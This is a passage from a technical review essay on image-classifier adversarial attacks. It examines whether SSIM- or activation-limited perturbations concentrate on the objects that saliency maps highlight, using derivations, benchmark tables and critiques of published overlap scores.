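where $g$ is the group's effect on the margin and $s$ is the factor by which its changes grow on the way to the penalised layer. Let the background group have $g = 10$ and $s = 10$, and the object group $g = 3$ and $s = 1$. With no perceptual penalty, the attack changes the background more than three times as much as the object. With both weights at 1, the background's share falls to $10/101 \approx 0.1$ while the object's is $3/2 = 1.5$, so the object changes about 15 times as much.

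The penalty favours pixels that alter the decision with little disturbance to the penalised layers. Its formula contains nothing about objects, so if object and background pixels swapped these effects, the same penalty would drive the changes into the background. Only experiments can show whether the favoured pixels lie on the object.

### Tests with and without the penalty

Elliott and colleagues turn the perturbation itself into a heat map by averaging its squared size over the colour channels at each pixel and usually blurring the result. Unlike the SSIM experiment, they don't need Grad-CAM++ or another method to supply a reference region. They ran three standard tests on VGG networks, a family of plain convolutional classifiers, and included a version of their attack without the perceptual penalty.

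Weak localisation measures how often a box drawn around the largest highlighted region fails to reach an IoU of 0.5 with a hand-drawn box around the object. The deletion test turns the highlighted pixels grey, starting with the most strongly highlighted, and records how quickly the classifier's score for the class falls. The insertion test restores the same pixels to a blurred copy and records how quickly the score rises. Both report the area under the resulting curve. In the pointing game, a method succeeds if the most strongly highlighted point of its map falls on an object of the named class.

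| Test | Without penalty | With penalty | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, perturbation maps unblurred (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Insertion, perturbation maps unblurred (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% | 86.6% |

The penalty helped in every test. Multiplying the map by the gradient of the class score lowered the localisation error further, to 0.41, the lowest of any method compared. The success rate in the pointing game improved more on difficult pictures, where the object is small and an object of another class is present, rising from 62.9% to 69.0%.

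Even without the penalty, the attack located objects slightly better than Grad-CAM. The penalty's improvement from 0.46 to 0.43 amounts to about 60 of the 2,000 test pictures. In the pointing game, choosing the centre of every picture succeeds 69.6% of the time. The plain L2 attack gained 11.6 points over that, and the penalty added another 3.9. These results don't fit the claim that ordinary perturbations miss the object, at least when the attack has an L2 limit and a blur smooths out its scattered changes. For their most striking pictures, Elliott and colleagues deliberately chose images on which the unpenalised perturbations failed to line up with the object, so those pictures exaggerate the contrast.

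A moderate blur improved the penalised version's insertion score from 0.54 to 0.62 but worsened its deletion score from 0.07 to 0.11. The best insertion and deletion scores therefore come from different maps.

One baseline poses a particular problem for the growth account. It marks the places where a picture differs most from a blurred copy of itself, so it finds fine detail without using a classifier. Its insertion score was 0.59, compared with 0.54 for the unpenalised attack at the same blur. A map can evidently gain some of its score on these tests just by marking the detailed parts of a picture. The penalised attack did better than this baseline on both measures, with 0.62 against 0.59 for insertion and 0.11 against 0.14 for deletion, so its map contains information beyond the location of fine detail.

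### Tuning the layers and the blur

The localisation error depended considerably on which layers were penalised. The published version of the paper gives the error for every consecutive range of layers in one network. Elliott and colleagues obtained their best unguided result, 0.425, by penalising layers 4 to 9. Penalising all the listed layers gave 0.456, penalising only the first gave 0.526, and penalising only the last gave 0.574. With no penalty and thresholds set the same way, the error was 0.50, so penalising the wrong layers seems to be worse than penalising none. However, the 0.50 figure comes from 2,000 images and the others from 1,000.

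This is hard to explain by growth alone. If changes grow all the way through the network, a penalty on the last layer should limit them where they are largest. Such a penalty may also obstruct the change of label, since activations near the output largely determine the label. However, penalising late layers worked better in the pointing game, and one of the two best settings there penalised only the last layer. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the pointing game requires only one correct point, whereas localisation requires the extent of the object.

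They chose the layers for localisation using the first 1,000 pictures and ran the final test on the first 2,000, so about half of the test pictures had already influenced the settings. The overlap was smaller for insertion and deletion, where they tuned on 500 pictures and tested on 5,000. This tuning probably inflates the penalised version's results a little, since the unpenalised version has no layers to choose.

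For the pointing game, Elliott and colleagues also chose the blur width separately for each version of the attack, using 48 for the penalised version and 62 for the unpenalised one. Blurs this wide pull the hottest point towards the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put the object. When the width was limited to 25, the penalised version dropped only to 84.8%, while the unpenalised one dropped to 78.8%, so the penalty's advantage grew from 3.9 points to 6. This is better evidence for the penalty than the main result because it depends less on the blur to locate the object.

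Some of the maps highlighted children next to a tricycle, people in front of a mountain and a person's legs behind a lawnmower. Localisation tests count these as errors. But a network may well have learned to associate children with tricycles, in which case the map would correctly show what the classifier uses, even though it fails to locate the tricycle.

### How this limit differs from SSIM

Unlike SSIM, the perceptual loss in Elliott and colleagues' method comes from the attacked network's own activations, so it depends on what that network has learned to detect. A change to the water beside a boat may have the same SSIM penalty for two networks but very different activation penalties if only one of them has learned to detect water.

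It is therefore less surprising when this limit steers changes towards the regions the classifier uses. The result also cannot be assumed to apply to the SSIM attack, which has access to activations only through the gradient. An SSIM limit might suppress the same directions in which perturbations grow through the layers, for instance if fine patterns in smooth areas both lower SSIM sharply and grow strongly. One could test this by attacking the same pictures under SSIM and L2 limits, with perturbations of matched size, and comparing the growth at each layer. If the SSIM perturbations grew as much as the L2 ones, the SSIM limit and the limit inside the network would need separate explanations.

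In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) argue that distances measured in an ordinary network's activations inherit the network's weaknesses. They also argue that the choice of distance decides whether a search finds a meaningful counterfactual or an adversarial example. They used an image generator to move gradually from one picture to another along the shortest path under several distances. Activations from an ordinary network gave more sensible intermediate pictures than pixel distances did, but objects still faded or abruptly changed class. Activations from a network trained to resist attacks gave smooth transitions.

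They then searched for counterfactual pictures of animals. A method that measured distance in the classifier's final features changed the label in 94% of cases, but its pictures barely moved into the region occupied by real examples of the new class, scoring 0.05 on average. Their own method, which uses robust features, changed the label in 95% of cases and scored 0.74. The choice of distance measure may not explain the whole gap, because the two methods also search differently and the score relies on robust features.

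By this argument, Elliott and colleagues' penalty could put changes on the right object without making them meaningful. Their perturbations remain invisible to people, whereas a counterfactual that explained the label "bird" would presumably have to alter the beak or the wings noticeably. Elliott and colleagues think this invisibility suggests that both accounts of adversarial examples are partly right, because many slight changes can still add up to a new label when their growth is restrained.

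### Gradients of robustly trained networks

Related work changes the network instead of the attack. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the input gradients of adversarially trained networks, whose training data included adversarial images. The gradients followed edges and other visible features, while those of ordinary networks looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues regarded these experiments as exploratory, but later work has found the same pattern many times. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for example, the gradients of adversarially trained face recognition models trace the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face.

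This resembles Elliott and colleagues' result, but robust training need not work by suppressing growth through the layers, as an example from Tsipras and colleagues shows. In this example, a classifier has one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of only 0.03 in the label's direction and random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak features keeps the mean at 0.03 but reduces the noise to 0.01, so a classifier that relies on them is right about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can reverse the sign of that mean and make the classifier wrong about 99.9% of the time. The same shift barely changes the strong feature, so a classifier that relies on it alone is still right 95% of the time.

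Ordinary training therefore spreads the gradient over thousands of weak features, while robust training concentrates it on one. The classifier in this example is linear and has a single layer, so changes to the input cannot grow from layer to layer. In real networks, too, ordinary training may produce a scattered gradient because faint patterns across the image help predict the label.

The effect also occurs without adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, studied randomised smoothing, which averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. When they followed the smoothed network's gradient a long way, the picture came to resemble the target class. Scattered features of the class appeared with little smoothing, and a single coherent object appeared with more. Ganz, Kawar and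 Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the converse. They trained networks directly to have gradients that match human perception, and the networks became more robust.

### Sensitivity to unrealistic changes

The account closest to Elliott and colleagues' comes from Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and researchers call this part the image manifold. A small change can move along the manifold, giving another realistic picture, or off it. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for small random noise, a model's relative sensitivity to off-manifold changes is the same quantity as the off-manifold share of its gradient:

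$$\frac{\text{output variance from off-manifold noise}}{\text{output variance from all noise}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{off}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2} .$$

If a gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 4 off it, the off-manifold part accounts for 16/25, or 64%, of its squared length. If training reduces the off-manifold length to 1, that share falls to 10%, and the gradient points mostly towards other realistic pictures.

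Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, but Srinivas and colleagues suggest that it reduces off-manifold sensitivity more because the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, and can become insensitive off it without doing worse on the training data. As they strengthened the robust training in their CIFAR-10 experiments, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. With still stronger training both fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients became less aligned with perception again. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that robust training reduces off-manifold sensitivity more.

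Elliott and colleagues also describe their penalty as a way of discouraging moves off the manifold. To this extent the two lines of work support each other, because in both, changes become more meaningful when the attack can no longer exploit sensitivity to unrealistic pictures. But a realistic change, such as turning a blue sky grey, need not fall on the object.

To explain why realistic changes would fall on the object, Srinivas and colleagues divide a picture into a signal, which carries information about the label, and a distractor, which carries none. They prove that the gradient of an ideal classifier lies entirely on the signal. They then added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distractor. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

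However, the signal is limited to the object only when the background gives no information about the class. Srinivas and colleagues point out that with many varied classes, the background may be informative everywhere, leaving no distractor. This may well be true of ImageNet, where boats appear on water and fish in anglers' hands. Their theory then predicts that gradients fall on whatever helps identify the label, which may include the water around a boat.

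### Sparse gradients without objects

Robust gradients may look tidy partly for a simpler reason, which is that adversarial training penalises large gradients. In the four-pixel example, the L-infinity attack with a limit of 2 raised the loss by 32, which is 2 times the sum of the absolute gradients (9 + 3 + 3 + 1). Training against such attacks therefore penalises that sum, which tends to push small gradients to exactly zero. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for two-layer networks and a close variant of adversarial training, in the limit of many examples, wide networks and weak attacks. Larger networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet behaved as the theory predicts.

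Training against L2 attacks, which penalises the Euclidean length of the gradient instead, did not increase sparsity on one of their measures, so sparsity seems to depend on the attack used in training. A map with a few bright pixels can look more meaningful than it is, but sparsity cannot fully explain the alignment with perception, which also appears under L2 training.

A more concentrated gradient map can also be less reliable. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised the concentration of gradient maps from 0.49 to 0.68, on a scale where higher values mean that fewer pixels dominate. But the maps became less stable, changing more when the network's output hardly changed. Smoothing the feature maps inside the network during training recovered some of the stability, most clearly on pictures of clothing,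 with almost no loss of concentration. Smoothing resembles Elliott and colleagues' penalty in that both restrain abrupt changes in internal activations, but smoothing alters the network itself.

Other training objectives also influence these maps. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture with different mixtures of two goals, predicting labels and modelling the pictures. The heat maps agreed best with regions that people had marked as informative when training combined both goals. So a match with human judgement is not by itself evidence of reduced growth through the layers.

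Research on robust networks makes it more plausible that scattered perturbations reflect the network's own sensitivities, and that removing some of those sensitivities brings changes closer to the object. It gives less support to the specific claim about growth. Applying Elliott and colleagues' penalty to a robustly trained network would be a more direct test. If the penalty works by blocking directions that robust training already blocks, it should improve localisation much less in that network than in an ordinary one.

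Ordinary networks may also contain more meaningful structure than their gradients show. In *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) computed a single perturbation over many pictures, so the peculiarities of individual pictures largely averaged out. Recognisable features of the target class appeared even in networks without robust training. The method also strengthened the parts of the perturbation that strongly activated the deeper layers, which probably helped those features to appear. Elliott and colleagues also obtained more meaningful perturbations from ordinary networks, but they penalised changes in activations, whereas Akhtar and colleagues encouraged high activations. Penalising changes is therefore unlikely to be the only way to get such perturbations.

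## The view that gradients and local contrast explain the location

Gradients and local contrast may also explain why the perturbation falls on the object, without structural similarity or the network's internal distances. An attack mostly changes pixels with large gradients, and these may tend to lie on objects because much of the evidence the classifier uses is there. A similarity score that allows more change where contrast is high could add to the effect, since objects usually have more contrast than the sky or wall behind them. The changes would then concentrate on the object even though the attack has no step that identifies objects.

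How much local contrast explains the location depends on whether the attacker computes SSIM over the whole image or over small patches. The two versions produce very different perturbations. FPGAP, the attack behind the ImageNet result, uses the whole-image version, in which local contrast has almost no influence on where the changes go.

### Contrast masking

Strong contrast hides small disturbances from the human eye, an effect called contrast masking. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) illustrates it with a noisy copy of a standard test photograph. The noise looks much stronger on the subject's smooth face than in the textured regions. The SSIM map reflects this difference, but a map of squared error does not.

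A small change barely alters a patch's variance, so the earlier formula for the drop in $S_2$ becomes roughly

$$\frac{\text{variance of the change}}{2\sigma_x^2 + C_2} .$$

The denominator is 858.5 for the earlier patch, which has a variance of 400, and 66.5 for the nearly flat patch, which has a variance of 4. For the same loss of similarity, an attacker can therefore change the pixels of the first patch about 3.6 times as much as those of the second. Whether this shifts the changes towards high-contrast patches depends on how the limit combines the patches. The results for the three cases below are derived from the SSIM formula, not from experiments, and like the attacks, they use the straight-line approximation of the loss.

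### Derivation: the whole picture as one window

Let $v$ be the original picture with its mean grey value subtracted, and $w$ the altered picture with its own mean subtracted. The limit on contrast and pattern is then

$$1 - S_2 = \frac{\lVert w - v \rVert^2}{\lVert v \rVert^2 + \lVert w \rVert^2 + c} \le \epsilon^2 ,$$

where $c$ is $C_2$ times the number of pixels. Multiplying out and writing $h = 1/(1 - \epsilon^2)$ gives

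$$\lVert w \rVert^2 - 2h\, w \cdot v + \lVert v \rVert^2 \le c\epsilon^2 h .$$

Completing the square turns this into

$$\lVert w - hv \rVert^2 \le (h^2 - 1)\lVert v \rVert^2 + c\epsilon^2 h .$$

The permitted pictures form a ball centred at $hv$, a copy of the original with slightly more contrast. In the ImageNet experiment, $\epsilon$ was 0.005, so $h$ was 1.000025 and the centre was almost exactly the original picture. The radius was about 0.7% of $\lVert v \rVert$. If the picture's grey values have a standard deviation of 50, this limit allows a typical change of about a third of a grey level per pixel in each round.

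This constraint is very nearly an ordinary L2 limit. SSIM affects only the radius of the L2 ball, which grows with the contrast of the whole image. A low-contrast misty landscape gets a smaller ball than a crowded market, but within either image, a change to a smooth area uses as much of the limit as an equal change to a textured one.

In the appendix to Pochimireddy and colleagues' paper, the formula for the squared radius has $h^2$ where it should have $h^2 - 1$. At $\epsilon = 0$, the limit permits no change in contrast or pattern, so the radius should be zero, as it is in the corrected formula. The printed formula gives a radius of $\lVert v \rVert$, which is enough to turn the picture into a uniform grey. The formula for the brightness limit has the same error, so at zero tolerance it would allow the mean to fall to zero or double.

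The experiments probably didn't use the printed radius. Whatever the tolerance, a step of that length would lower $S_2$ for the whole picture to about 0.67 if the gradient were unrelated to the picture's pattern, and to about 0.8 at best. Pochimireddy and colleagues report an average SSIM of about 0.998 on ImageNet, which would be very hard to reach with such large steps.

### Derivation: the average over patches

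The usual SSIM of a picture is the average of many local scores, as *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) defines it. To keep the algebra short, suppose that the patches don't overlap and that each keeps its mean brightness. For small changes, a limit on the average over $P$ patches is approximately

$$\frac{1}{P} \sum_p \frac{\lVert \delta_p \rVert^2}{2\lVert v_p \rVert^2 + c} \le \epsilon^2 ,$$

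where $\delta_p$ is the change to patch $p$, $v_p$ is the patch with its mean subtracted, and $c$ is now $C_2$ times the number of pixels in a patch. At the best step, the attacker can no longer gain by making a slightly larger change in one patch and a slightly smaller one in another. This condition gives

$$\delta_p \propto \left(2\lVert v_p \rVert^2 + c\right) g_p ,$$

where $g_p$ is the gradient in the patch with its average subtracted. The attack multiplies the gradient by a factor that grows with local contrast.

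Suppose a picture consists of an object patch with values 100, 140, 100 and 140, and a sky patch with values 118, 122, 118 and 122. The gradient is 3, 3, −3 and −3 on the object and 1, 1, −1 and −1 on the sky. The table compares three steps of the same total Euclidean length, about 5.7.

| Limit | Change per object pixel | Change per sky pixel | Rise in loss | Average drop in $S_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
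| L-infinity | 2.00 | 2.00 | 32.0 | 0.031 |
| L2 | 2.68 | 0.89 | 35.8 | 0.010 |
| Average SSIM | 2.83 | 0.07 | 34.2 | 0.005 |

The L2 attack changes the object's pixels three times as much as the sky's, in proportion to the gradient. The attack limited by average SSIM uses the same gradient but changes the object's pixels 39 times as much as the sky's. It raises the loss slightly less than the L2 attack and causes about half as much structural damage. The difference between the attacks is due entirely to contrast. If the gradient were equally strong in both patches, the L2 attack would change them equally, but the SSIM attack would still change the object 13 times as much as the sky.

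Under the same formula, the SSIM limit can move changes away from the object. Suppose a smooth white hull has a variance of 4 and a gradient of 3, and the choppy water around it has a variance of 400 and a gradient of 1. An L2 attack changes the hull's pixels three times as much as the water's, while an attack under the SSIM limit changes the water's pixels about 4.3 times as much as the hull's. Photographs of smooth objects against detailed backgrounds would therefore distinguish this view from the view that structural similarity leads an attack to meaningful regions. If gradients and local contrast explain the location, the changes should overlap less with the object in these photographs.

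The explanation also depends on the assumption that each patch keeps its mean brightness. Brightening a patch evenly barely lowers its SSIM, so an attacker who could shift the brightness of each patch might still change the sky with little loss of similarity. Real SSIM windows overlap, which would penalise sharp steps between neighbouring patches but still allow gradual shading. The benefit to the attacker would depend on how strongly the classifier responds to broad changes in brightness.

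### Derivation: a separate limit for every patch

An attacker might instead have to keep every patch above the same minimum similarity. No patch can then use the tolerance that another leaves unused, so the best step uses the full allowance everywhere:

$$\delta_p = \epsilon \sqrt{2\lVert v_p \rVert^2 + c} \; \frac{g_p}{\lVert g_p \rVert} .$$

As in an L-infinity attack, the strength of the gradient no longer affects the perturbation, though its pattern within the patch still does. With a minimum $S_2$ of 0.99, the object's pixels in the example would change by about 2.9 grey levels and the sky's by about 0.8, no matter how little the sky affected the classifier's output.

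A plain map of pixel differences would show more change on the object, because its contrast is higher. The SSIM map would be flat, with a score of 0.99 in every patch, so any threshold would count either the whole picture as perturbed or none of it. In the first case, precision would equal the base rate. A strict local limit on structural change would therefore remove the overlap that researchers have used as evidence for the structural view, at least when they measure the change with SSIM.

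### Which limit FPGAP uses

| SSIM limit | Change to a patch | Drop in the SSIM map |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture as one window | follows the gradient | larger where contrast is low |
| Average over patches | gradient multiplied by contrast | larger where contrast is high |
| Separate limit on each patch | larger where contrast is high, whatever the gradient's strength | equal everywhere |

FPGAP matches the whole-picture case. With the corrected radius $r$, its formula amounts to

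$$x' = x + (h - 1)v + r\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert} .$$

Without the middle term, this is the fast gradient method under an L2 limit, with $r$ as the step length. At the tolerance in the ImageNet experiment, the middle term raises the picture's contrast by 0.0025% and is nearly 300 times shorter than the gradient step. Pochimireddy and colleagues noticed the resemblance but attributed their method's much better precision and fooling rate to its two differences from the fast gradient method, the radius and the shifted centre. However, the radius is a single number for the whole picture, so it cannot move changes from the sky to the boat, and the shift in the centre is too small to matter.

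In each round, FPGAP changes pixels almost exactly in proportion to the gradient, as an L2 attack does, which seriously weakens the claim that SSIM is responsible for the location. FPGAP's higher overlap with the heat maps must then come from something else, such as the length and number of its steps or its stopping as soon as the label changes. The slower method, PGAP, uses the same whole-picture limit but also fixes the mean, which makes little difference in a large photograph. Changing pixels in proportion to the gradient would also explain why PGD's changes under an L2 limit concentrated around the digit on MNIST when it ran for longer.

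Local contrast cannot explain the FPGAP result. In the two-patch example, the L2 step changes the object's pixels three times as much as the sky's, yet the sky's SSIM score drops by 0.012 and the object's by only 0.008. The SSIM map would show a larger drop on the object only if the gradient there were more than about 3.6 times as strong as in the sky. Contrast masking in the map therefore tends to reduce the overlap that Pochimireddy and colleagues found, at least where the highlighted region has more contrast than its surroundings. The gradient is the more promising part of the explanation for their attack, though contrast may still matter for attacks that limit the average of local scores.

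### Overlap without a perceptual limit

If gradients explain much of where perturbations fall, perturbations from attacks that never measure perceptual similarity should also overlap with heat maps, and the overlap should be greater when the attacks' limits let them concentrate on pixels with large gradients. *Structured Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) supports this prediction.

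Their attack divides a photograph into squares of 13 by 13 pixels, measures the Euclidean length of the change in each square, and uses the sum as a penalty. The optimisation repeatedly shortens the change in every square by a fixed amount, or sets it to zero if it was already shorter than that. If the amount is 2, changes of length 5 and 1.5 become 3 and 0. Squares that contribute little to the attack therefore end up unchanged, whatever they show.

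To measure the overlap, Xu and colleagues defined an interpretability score,

$$\mathrm{IS} = \frac{\lVert B \circ \delta \rVert_2}{\lVert \delta \rVert_2} ,$$

where $B$ is 1 in the region that the heat map highlights and 0 elsewhere, so that multiplying by it pixel by pixel keeps only the changes inside that region. The square of the score is the share of the squared change that lies there. Over 500 ImageNet examples, the group-sparse attack averaged 0.77. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a successful perturbation with a small L2 length, averaged 0.65. These scores correspond to roughly 59% and 42% of the squared change.

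*Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* made a larger comparison, scoring four attacks on 5,000 ImageNet examples. It defined the highlighted region as the top 30% of each heat map, so a perfectly even perturbation would score $\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.55. The group-sparse attack again had the highest score, and iterated FGSM, which uses only the gradient's sign, had the lowest. The table gives the average size of each attack's perturbations on a ResNet, a common type of deep convolutional network. Each photograph has about 268,000 input values, each with a full range of 1.

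| Attack | Values changed | L2 length | Largest change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 266,031 | 2.63 | 0.017 | lowest |
| Carlini–Wagner | 268,117 | 0.70 | 0.028 | between |
| Elastic net | 66,584 | 1.52 | 0.234 | between |
| Group-sparse | 30,823 | 1.25 | 0.105 | highest |

Both the Carlini–Wagner attack and iterated FGSM changed practically every value, but the Carlini–Wagner attack distributed the change less evenly, and its perturbations overlapped more with the heat maps. The group-sparse perturbations overlapped the most, although they were almost twice as long as the Carlini–Wagner ones. This ranking by overlap is roughly what one would expect if the gradient is stronger in the highlighted regions and the attacks differ in how far they can exploit that.

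The ranking was the same with Grad-CAM++, plain class activation maps and RISE, a method that covers random parts of a picture and records how the classifier's score changes. Class activation maps and RISE don't use gradients in the same way as Grad-CAM++, so the agreement between attack and heat map doesn't seem to arise only because the attack and Grad-CAM++ both use gradients.

The attacks in these overlap comparisons were targeted, so each had to produce a particular wrong label. A targeted attack also has to create evidence for the new label. When Xu and colleagues made a network label an ostrich as a unicycle, the changed area resembled a unicycle's frame. FPGAP has no target label, so scores from the two settings may not be comparable, although the attacks could well rank in a similar order.

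Later group-sparse attacks give the same general picture. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, charge the attacker for each group of neighbouring pixels that contains a change. The charge for a group is

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \delta_p \rVert^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $s$ is a small constant that controls how quickly the charge rises. An unchanged group costs nothing, while a clearly changed one costs nearly 1 however large the change is. Overlapping groups let the attack choose the position and shape of the area it changes. The attack succeeded on all test images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and Heshmati and colleagues report that the changed areas highlight regions critical to the network.

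The researchers also explain that limiting how many individual pixels can change usually produces scattered changes rather than coherent regions. The tidy patches in group-sparse perturbations therefore result partly from the grouping they chose. The gradient may determine which squares remain in the perturbation, but it doesn't necessarily produce a compact region by itself.

### Attacks that avoid smooth areas

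Some attacks build contrast masking directly into their limits. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, object that a uniform limit on pixel changes has to be very small, because people easily spot almost any variation in an area of uniform colour such as sky. They scale the limit for each pixel to the local variation instead. For a greyscale picture, the permitted change is

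$$|\delta_i| \le \kappa \sqrt{\min(\sigma_i^{\text{across}}, \sigma_i^{\text{down}})} ,$$

where the two standard deviations come from the pixel and its immediate neighbours in each direction, and $\kappa$ sets the overall strength. The square root makes the limit less uneven, so that a pixel with 16 times as much local variation may change four times as much.

This resembles the separate SSIM limit on every patch, except that Croce and Hein also limit how many pixels may change. In one of their examples, the attack altered 2.7% of the pixels without a visible effect, while an attack that altered as many pixels under a uniform limit left obvious marks. Against ordinary networks, the attack succeeded on roughly 50–70% of images. So an attacker can often fool a classifier without touching smooth areas, but the restriction makes the attack less reliable. Croce and Hein designed the attack to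 be hard to see and did not compare the changed pixels with objects or heat maps.

An attack whose constraint ignores local contrast provides stronger evidence for the role of the gradient. *Frequency-driven Imperceptible Adversarial Attack on Semantic Similarity* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2022) starts with an attack that makes the network's final features less similar to those of the original picture. It then adds a penalty on changes to the picture's low-frequency component, which contains its broad shapes. With the wavelet used in the paper, this component is the picture with every block of 2 by 2 pixels replaced by its average.

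Without the penalty, the changes tended to fall on the object and some of the smooth background. With it, they gradually moved to edges and complex textures. The average low-frequency distortion on ImageNet fell from 1.05 to 0.06, while the success rate fell only from 98.6% to 98.0%.

Luo and colleagues wanted to hide the changes where people would be least likely to notice them, but their penalty depends only on the perturbation because the averaging step is linear. A fine checkerboard pattern doesn't change the block averages, so it incurs no penalty in either a clear sky or a mass of bubbles. The penalty is lower for fine patterns than for broad ones, regardless of the texture of the image beneath them. If the changes still gather at edges, it is probably because fine changes affect the network's features more there. The gradient could therefore draw a perturbation to detailed areas even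 when the constraint does not.

Luo and colleagues show this movement in example pictures but do not measure it over a whole dataset. Their pictures are also evidence against a simple version of the gradient view, because the Carlini–Wagner attack, which has an L2 penalty, left noticeable noise on smooth backgrounds. Gradients may be larger on objects on average, but they are evidently large enough elsewhere for an L2 attack to change the background too.

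### Where SSIM departs from human vision

Contrast masking is the main reason to think that a limit on SSIM matches human perception, but the SSIM formula captures masking only roughly. *Understanding SSIM* points out that masking happens within a single picture, when the surroundings make a disturbance harder to see. SSIM compares the contrast of corresponding patches in two pictures, which a viewer may never see side by side.

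Any SSIM window that contains a sharp edge has a high variance, even if both sides of the edge are smooth. Noise in a band of clear sky next to a ship's hull therefore lowers the score very little, although a person might see it at once. *Understanding SSIM* gives an example in which the score stays close to 1 along edges although the error is large across the whole picture. Croce and Hein treat edges more cautiously by taking the smaller of the two standard deviations, so a pixel on a perfectly horizontal or vertical edge cannot change. An attack limited by local SSIM might put changes just outside an object's outline, and researchers could mistake these for changes that follow the object's shape.

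Darkness can also affect where the perturbation falls, because SSIM heavily penalises barely visible changes near black. Raising a black patch by two grey levels lowers its SSIM roughly 3,000 times as much as the same shift in a mid-grey patch. A constraint on local brightness similarity would therefore tightly restrict changes in shadows. In photographs of a well-lit object against a dark background, this alone could push changes towards the object.

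The SSIM score also depends on resolution. *Understanding SSIM* compares a smooth ramp from dark to light with its mirror image. When the ramps are 256 pixels across, the part of the score that compares pattern is 0.86, because brightness barely varies within a window and the constant in the formula dominates. When they are 16 pixels across, it is −0.90. The tolerance for a given pattern can therefore differ between a small MNIST digit and a large photograph, so results from one may not hold for the other.

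SSIM can also miss colour differences, because many programs convert a picture to grey before computing it. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of visibly different colours that score about 0.99. Pochimireddy and colleagues partly avoided this problem in their example maps by computing a separate map for each colour channel.

SSIM may also be closer to squared error than is often assumed. *Understanding SSIM* cites work by Dosselman and Yang, who compared SSIM without its constants to squared error over the same local windows. Across a range of images, the $R^2$ between the two was 0.93 to 1, where 1 means that one measure predicts the other perfectly. They compared how the measures rank distorted pictures, so their result doesn't imply that an attack limited by SSIM would change the same parts of an image as one limited by squared error.

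Recent attacks still use SSIM, but they may not depend on its exact form. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) blends the outputs of ten existing attacks, using learned weights that balance attack success against SSIM. Results were comparable when other perceptual measures replaced SSIM, including one that compares neural network activations. If the locations of the perturbations also stayed the same after such a replacement, it would be hard to attribute them to SSIM's particular treatment of contrast.

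## The view that the overlap scores create much of the effect

FPGAP and L2 PGD change pixels in nearly the same way, roughly in proportion to the gradient, yet in the ImageNet experiment FPGAP had a precision of 0.358 and L2 PGD only 0.167. If the SSIM limit has little effect on where the changes fall, something else must explain most of this gap, and the scoring is an obvious candidate. Pochimireddy and colleagues counted a pixel as perturbed when its value in the SSIM map was more than 0.11 below 1, and they applied this rule to attacks that had changed the pictures by very different amounts. Two attacks that changed the same places could then get different scores, because one made larger changes or because SSIM is more sensitive in some parts of a picture.

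The published results allow a partial test of this view. The estimates below are only approximate because they are calculated from averages over the whole dataset, not measured on individual images.

### Correcting for chance

The published table omits the base rate, but we can estimate it from the FGSM results. With FGSM, 98% of all pixels counted as perturbed, so its precision of 0.161 is nearly equal to the base rate. Grad-CAM++ therefore highlighted about 16% of the average image.

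Readers can use that figure to compare each attack's precision with the base rate. They can also use it to estimate the ordinary IoU, which is not in the table, and the IoU that the same number of randomly placed marks would reach.

| Attack | Pixels marked | Precision | Precision divided by base rate | Estimated IoU | IoU expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 98% | 0.161 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
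| FGM | 67% | 0.198 | 1.2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| PGD, L-infinity | 32% | 0.133 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| PGD, L2 | 30% | 0.167 | 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| FPGAP | 4.5% | 0.358 | 2.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

The ranking reverses on IoU alone, and FPGAP comes last. This is weak evidence about location, because FPGAP marked so few pixels that its IoU could not have exceeded about 0.28 even if all of them had been inside the region. Relative to chance, FPGAP ranks first again, with an IoU more than twice what random marks would give.

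The table replaces ordinary IoU with the overlap between the marked pixels and everything outside the reference region, so a lower score is meant to be better. FPGAP scored 0.037 and FGSM 0.826. Nearly all of FPGAP's advantage on this measure comes from marking few pixels, since an attack that marked 4.5% of the pixels at random would score about 0.045.

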